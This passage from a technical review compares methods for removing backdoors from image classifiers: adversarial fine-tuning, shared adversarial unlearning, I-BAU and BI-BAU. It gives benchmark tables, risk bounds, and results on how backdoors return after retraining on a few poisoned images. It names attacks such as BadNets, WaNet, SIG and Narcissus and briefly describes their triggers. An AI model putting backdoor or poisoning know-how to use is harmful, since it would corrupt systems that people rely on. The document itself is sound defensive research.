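These are the results on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and ASR second:

| Backdoor | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning, clean images | Full defence, partly poisoned sample |
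|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.7% / 100% | 85.8% / 6.5% | 94.2% / 1.1% | 93.3% / 1.4% |
| Blend | 94.6% / 100% | 87.5% / 11.3% | 94.0% / 0.9% | 92.0% / 0.6% |
| SIG | 94.8% / 99.0% | 87.3% / 4.1% | 93.4% / 1.4% | 92.5% / 0.3% |
| Input-Aware | 94.7% / 99.2% | 94.0% / 8.8% | 93.0% / 1.1% | 92.3% / 0.5% |
| WaNet | 94.2% / 99.5% | 93.4% / 12.8% | 94.3% / 0.5% | 94.1% / 0.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning already cut the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 8.7%, so most of the drop did not require adversarial examples. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples removed most of the rest and kept accuracy about four points higher than ordinary fine-tuning did. However, the figures for adversarial fine-tuning originally come from Mu and colleagues, who chose the perturbation settings separately for each backdoor attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do.

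As the backdoor disappears, step 2 becomes ordinary adversarial training, so the network should also become harder to fool. For the Blend model, robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 50.6% with Mu and colleagues' method and to 59.4% with the full defence. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the full defence reached 76.1%, close to standard adversarial training's 77.5%. Zhao and Wressnegger's adversarially trained networks scored only about 47% at 8/255, so Niu and colleagues probably used a weaker attack in that comparison.

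### Backdoor risk and adversarial risk

Most adversarial examples have nothing to do with the backdoor, and training on all of them costs accuracy. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, work out which ones matter for repair. Write $h_0$ for the backdoored network, $h$ for the repaired one, and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations. They define two risks over clean images from outside the target class:

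- The backdoor risk $R_{bd}$ is the share that $h$ assigns to the target class once the trigger is added, which is the ASR.
- The adversarial risk $R_{adv}$ is the share for which some perturbation in $S$ makes $h$ give a wrong answer.

If the trigger's change belongs to $S$, every successful trigger is also a successful adversarial perturbation, so $R_{bd}\le R_{adv}$. Lowering the adversarial risk far enough must therefore lower the backdoor risk. But the bound is loose, since an ordinary clean network has an adversarial risk near 100% at 8/255 and a backdoor risk near zero.

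Wei and colleagues call an adversarial example shared if both networks give it the same wrong class:

$$h(x+\delta)=h_0(x+\delta)\neq y.$$

A trigger that survives the repair produces shared examples, because both networks still answer with the target class. If the trigger worked on an image before the repair, a perturbation that fools only the repaired network, or sends the two networks to different wrong classes, cannot be that trigger still at work. Let $D$ be the clean images outside the target class and $D_s$ those on which the trigger originally worked. With $\mathbb 1$ equal to 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, the tighter measure is

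$$R_{sub}=\frac{1}{|D|}\Big[\sum_{x\in D_s}\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb 1\{h(x+\delta)=h_0(x+\delta)\neq y\}+\sum_{x\in D\setminus D_s}\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb 1\{h(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big],$$

and it satisfies $R_{bd}\le R_{sub}\le R_{adv}$.

For example, suppose the trigger originally worked on 98 of 100 images. After a partial repair, it works on 10, and 90 images each have some perturbation that fools the repaired network. If 30 of the original 98 have a shared adversarial example, and the two images on which the trigger originally failed are still vulnerable, the three risks are 10%, 32% and 90%.

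The defender doesn't know $D_s$ or the target class, so the practical method looks for shared examples on all the clean images. This treats the trigger as if it had worked on every image, which changes the measure by at most the share of images on which the trigger originally failed. For a backdoor with an ASR of 97%, the change is at most three percentage points.

### Unlearning the shared examples

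The method alternates between two problems, which makes it a bi-level optimisation. The inner one searches for a shared adversarial example for each image, using five steps of PGD with a budget of 0.2, or 51/255. It maximises

$$\frac{0.01}{2}\Big[L(h(x+\delta),y)+L(h_0(x+\delta),y)\Big]-\mathrm{JS}\big(p(x+\delta),p_0(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first part rewards fooling both networks. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two networks' predicted probabilities $p$ and $p_0$ differ, so subtracting it rewards agreement.

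The outer problem adjusts the weights to keep the loss on clean images low, with an added penalty of $-\log(1-p_{\tilde y})$, where $p_{\tilde y}$ is the probability that the repaired network gives to the original network's wrong prediction. The penalty is 2.3 if this probability is still 90%, and 0.1 if it has fallen to 10%. It doesn't depend on whether the rest of the probability goes to the true class or to a different wrong one.

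Wei and colleagues compared their method with I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning), which searches for one perturbation that fools the network on many images at once and trains the network to ignore it:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\delta\in S}\;\mathbb E_x\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

Each weight update also changes which perturbation is worst. Simply alternating between finding the worst perturbation and updating the weights gives unstable results, so I-BAU uses an implicit gradient, which accounts for how that perturbation changes with the weights.

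Both methods used clean images equal to 5% of the training set. These are the results on VGG19 networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after I-BAU | ASR after shared unlearning | Triggered images then classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.9% | 25.7% | 0.1% | 32.8% |
| Blend | 99.1% | 59.9% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| Input-Aware | 94.6% | 26.2% | 12.5% | 46.2% |
| LF | 93.9% | 79.1% | 6.4% | 72.5% |
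| SIG | 99.8% | 90.9% | 0.1% | 10.8% |
| SSBA | 91.9% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 78.7% |
| WaNet | 88.9% | 25.8% | 5.3% | 83.4% |

Average clean accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.7% with I-BAU and to 85.0% with shared unlearning. After the repair, SIG's ASR is low because its trigger almost never leads to the target class, but the last column shows that the network still misclassifies 89% of the images with the trigger. The penalty decreases when the network stops predicting its previous wrong class, even if the new prediction is also wrong. Recovery was better on PreAct-ResNet18, at 89% for BadNets and 58% for SIG.

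Wei and colleagues object that I-BAU assumes one trigger works on every image. That assumption may explain why I-BAU left Input-Aware at 63.4% on PreAct-ResNet18, but it doesn't explain why SIG, which adds the same ripple to every image, survived on VGG19.

To see which half of their method mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced each half in turn with its counterpart from standard adversarial training. The averages below cover BadNets, Blend and LF on Tiny-ImageNet, with clean accuracy first and ASR second:

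| | Penalise the old wrong answer | Train on the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Shared adversarial examples | 51.1% / 0.3% | 37.4% / 0.7% |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 52.9% / 55.5% | 46.6% / 18.1% |

The shared examples remove the backdoor, and the milder penalty preserves accuracy. This is good evidence that the choice of adversarial examples matters, since the budget and training schedule were the same in all four conditions.

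The method failed against WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet. Wei and colleagues report that the warp's largest change to a colour value averages 0.35 there and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against a budget of 0.2. The bound does not apply when a trigger exceeds the budget and so lies outside $S$, but the method can still work. It cut BadNets to 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, even though a white patch on a dark background exceeds the budget by much more than the warp does. This is probably because a smaller pattern can sometimes activate the same backdoor.

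### Repair as deliberate forgetting

Many repairs stop the trigger from working but leave a backdoor that a few poisoned images can restore. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, from June 2026, sets out conditions for a repair that removes the backdoor completely. It treats the network as learning three tasks in turn: ordinary classification, the backdoor, and the repair. Networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers usually try to prevent this, but the repair aims to cause it for the backdoor alone.

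The paper defines backdoor unlearning as complete if the repaired network gives the same outputs as a clean network on both ordinary and triggered images. Its analysis uses an approximation for very wide networks, in which outputs change linearly with the weights:

$$f_{\text{after}}(x)=f_{\text{before}}(x)+\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(x),\;\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}}\big\rangle.$$

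Write $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$ for the weights after the clean task, the backdoor and the repair. The first proposition states that the gradients of the repair examples should be parallel to the backdoor's weight change, $\theta_b-\theta_c$, and perpendicular to the weight change that the clean task produced. The repair can then reverse the backdoor's change without disturbing ordinary classification:

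$$\theta_u-\theta_b=-(\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

The second proposition turns this into a requirement on each adversarial example $\tilde x$. With $y_t$ for the target class and $y$ for the true one, the backdoored and clean networks must satisfy

$$f_b(\tilde x)=y_t,\qquad f_c(\tilde x)=y.$$

The example must therefore behave like a real triggered image. A perturbed cat that the backdoored network classifies as a dog fails the first condition. A perturbed cat that a clean network would also classify as an airplane fails the second, because it contains ordinary evidence for that class.

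The paper presents these conditions as necessary. They describe one good way to repair a network, but the proof does not rule out others. Restoring the right outputs on triggered images only requires the sum of the two weight changes to be perpendicular to those images' gradients. A network has far more weights than the attacker has poisoned images, so many changes other than an exact reversal would work. The step from parallel gradients to matching predictions is also informal.

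The resulting method, BI-BAU, uses the partly repaired network in place of a clean one, which is unavailable. In its inner step, it searches for perturbations that fool the original backdoored network but that the repaired network still classifies correctly, whereas shared unlearning searches for perturbations that fool both. A further term favours perturbations that shift the features in the direction given by the original network's last-layer weights minus the repaired network's.

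The outer step trains on these examples with their true labels. One penalty protects weights that matter for clean images, and another encourages changes to weights that matter for the adversarial examples. If the defender doesn't know the target class, the search accepts any misclassification by the original network.

The paper compared the methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, again with clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The attacks included Refool, which adds a faint reflection to the image. Before repair, every backdoor had an ASR of at least 99%:

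| Backdoor | I-BAU | Shared unlearning | BI-BAU, target known | BI-BAU, target unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Blend | 46.4% | 8.0% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 2.8% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Refool | 12.3% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Input-Aware | 4.3% | 6.8% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| SSBA | 9.6% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| SIG | 93.6% | 35.2% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Narcissus | 99.7% | 10.3% | 15.1% | 2.2% |

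The repaired networks were then briefly retrained on one to five poisoned images and a few clean ones. Over ten attacks, the average ASR rose to 77.7% after shared unlearning but only 12.5% after BI-BAU with an unknown target. Repair with the attacker's real trigger and correct labels, meant as an ideal, gave 10.0%. The small gap between BI-BAU and the ideal is partly misleading, because two attacks, Refool and SSBA, produced almost all of the ideal repair's average. On the other eight, ASR averaged 0.4% after the ideal repair and 13.3% after BI-BAU, so BI-BAU probably left some of the backdoor in place.

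In a smaller test on four attacks, standard adversarial training left an attack success rate of 5.3%, but retraining raised it to 65.7%. Adding only the terms that align the repair with the backdoor kept the rate after retraining to 6.8%. Whether or not the proofs hold, choosing examples that act like the trigger made the repair more resistant to retraining.

### When the target class does not attract perturbations

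Niu and colleagues' explanation of why their defence works requires untargeted adversarial examples to be classified as the backdoor's target class. In Abad and colleagues' WaNet network, only about 1% were. At that rate, 2,500 clean images would yield about 25 useful examples per pass, and training on the rest would mostly correct ordinary confusions, such as cats with dogs. The defence might still work, since even fine-tuning on unperturbed images weakens many backdoors, but the adversarial examples' resemblance to triggered images would no longer explain why.

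Shared unlearning depends less directly on attraction to the target class. Its bound counts every perturbation in $S$, but the algorithm trains on only one per image at a time. If PGD finds perturbations that make both networks classify an image as "dog", the update lowers the probability of "dog". Later rounds might find perturbations that lead to the target class once training has removed the easier misclassifications, but training might end first. I-BAU has a similar problem, because the most damaging perturbation over many images need not be related to the trigger.

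A defender who knows the target class can aim the adversarial perturbations at it, as one version of BI-BAU does. If untargeted perturbations had only a weak tendency to land in the target class in the ResNet-18 networks, this version should have removed more of the backdoors than the version that accepts any wrong class. It did worse on average, with an ASR of 4.8% against 1.4%. Either untargeted perturbations already tend to land in the target class in these networks, or landing there matters less than the theory suggests.

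On vision transformers, the results depend on the trigger. After repair and retraining, the BadNets backdoor returned to 55.0% when the defender had not known the target and to 0.8% when they had. This fits the finding that PGD rarely activates patch backdoors in transformers on its own. The Input-Aware backdoor showed the opposite pattern, returning to 10.4% without knowledge of the target and 47.7% with it.

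None of these studies repaired a network already known to lack the attraction. Abad and colleagues' networks would be good ones to test. One could fine-tune separate copies on untargeted examples, on examples aimed at the target class, and on examples aimed at some other class, then compare how much of the backdoor remained in each copy.

The closest evidence comes from SIG and Narcissus, whose triggers share features with the target class. In a study that poisoned 2.5% of the training set, I-BAU failed against both attacks, and shared unlearning left SIG's attack success rate at 35.2%. In Wei and colleagues' earlier tests on PreAct-ResNet18, which poisoned 10%, both methods cut SIG's success rate to below 2%. At 10%, every target-class image carries SIG's ripple, so the network never sees that class without it. The network would then learn something new from clean images of the class, which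 may explain why shared unlearning raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% in that test.

### What the repairs cost

These are the averages on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Data needed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning | clean images, 5% of training set | 94.6% → 93.8% | 99.5% → 1.0% |
| Mu and colleagues, no clean data | whole poisoned training set | 94.6% → 93.5% | 99.5% → 3.2% |
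| Niu and colleagues, full defence | partly poisoned sample, 10% of training set | 94.6% → 92.8% | 99.5% → 0.7% |
| I-BAU | clean images, 5% of training set | 89.9% → 86.8% | 99.6% → 33.8% |
| Shared unlearning | clean images, 5% of training set | 89.9% → 83.8% | 99.6% → 10.0% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | clean images, 5% of training set | 89.9% → 85.6% | 99.6% → 1.4% |

The first three rows cover five attacks, and the last three cover a harder set of eight from the June 2026 comparison. I-BAU left an average ASR of 7.9% in Niu and colleagues' tests but 33.8% in that comparison, so the table doesn't show that adversarial fine-tuning is better than BI-BAU.

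Accuracy falls most when the backdoor and the target class share features. When the target class was unknown, BI-BAU lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for SIG and 8.9 for Narcissus, compared with 1.9 for BadNets. An attacker can exploit this by training the network to give triggered images features close to those of the target class. Against two such attacks, BI-BAU still cut the ASR to 2.3% and 9.6%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%.
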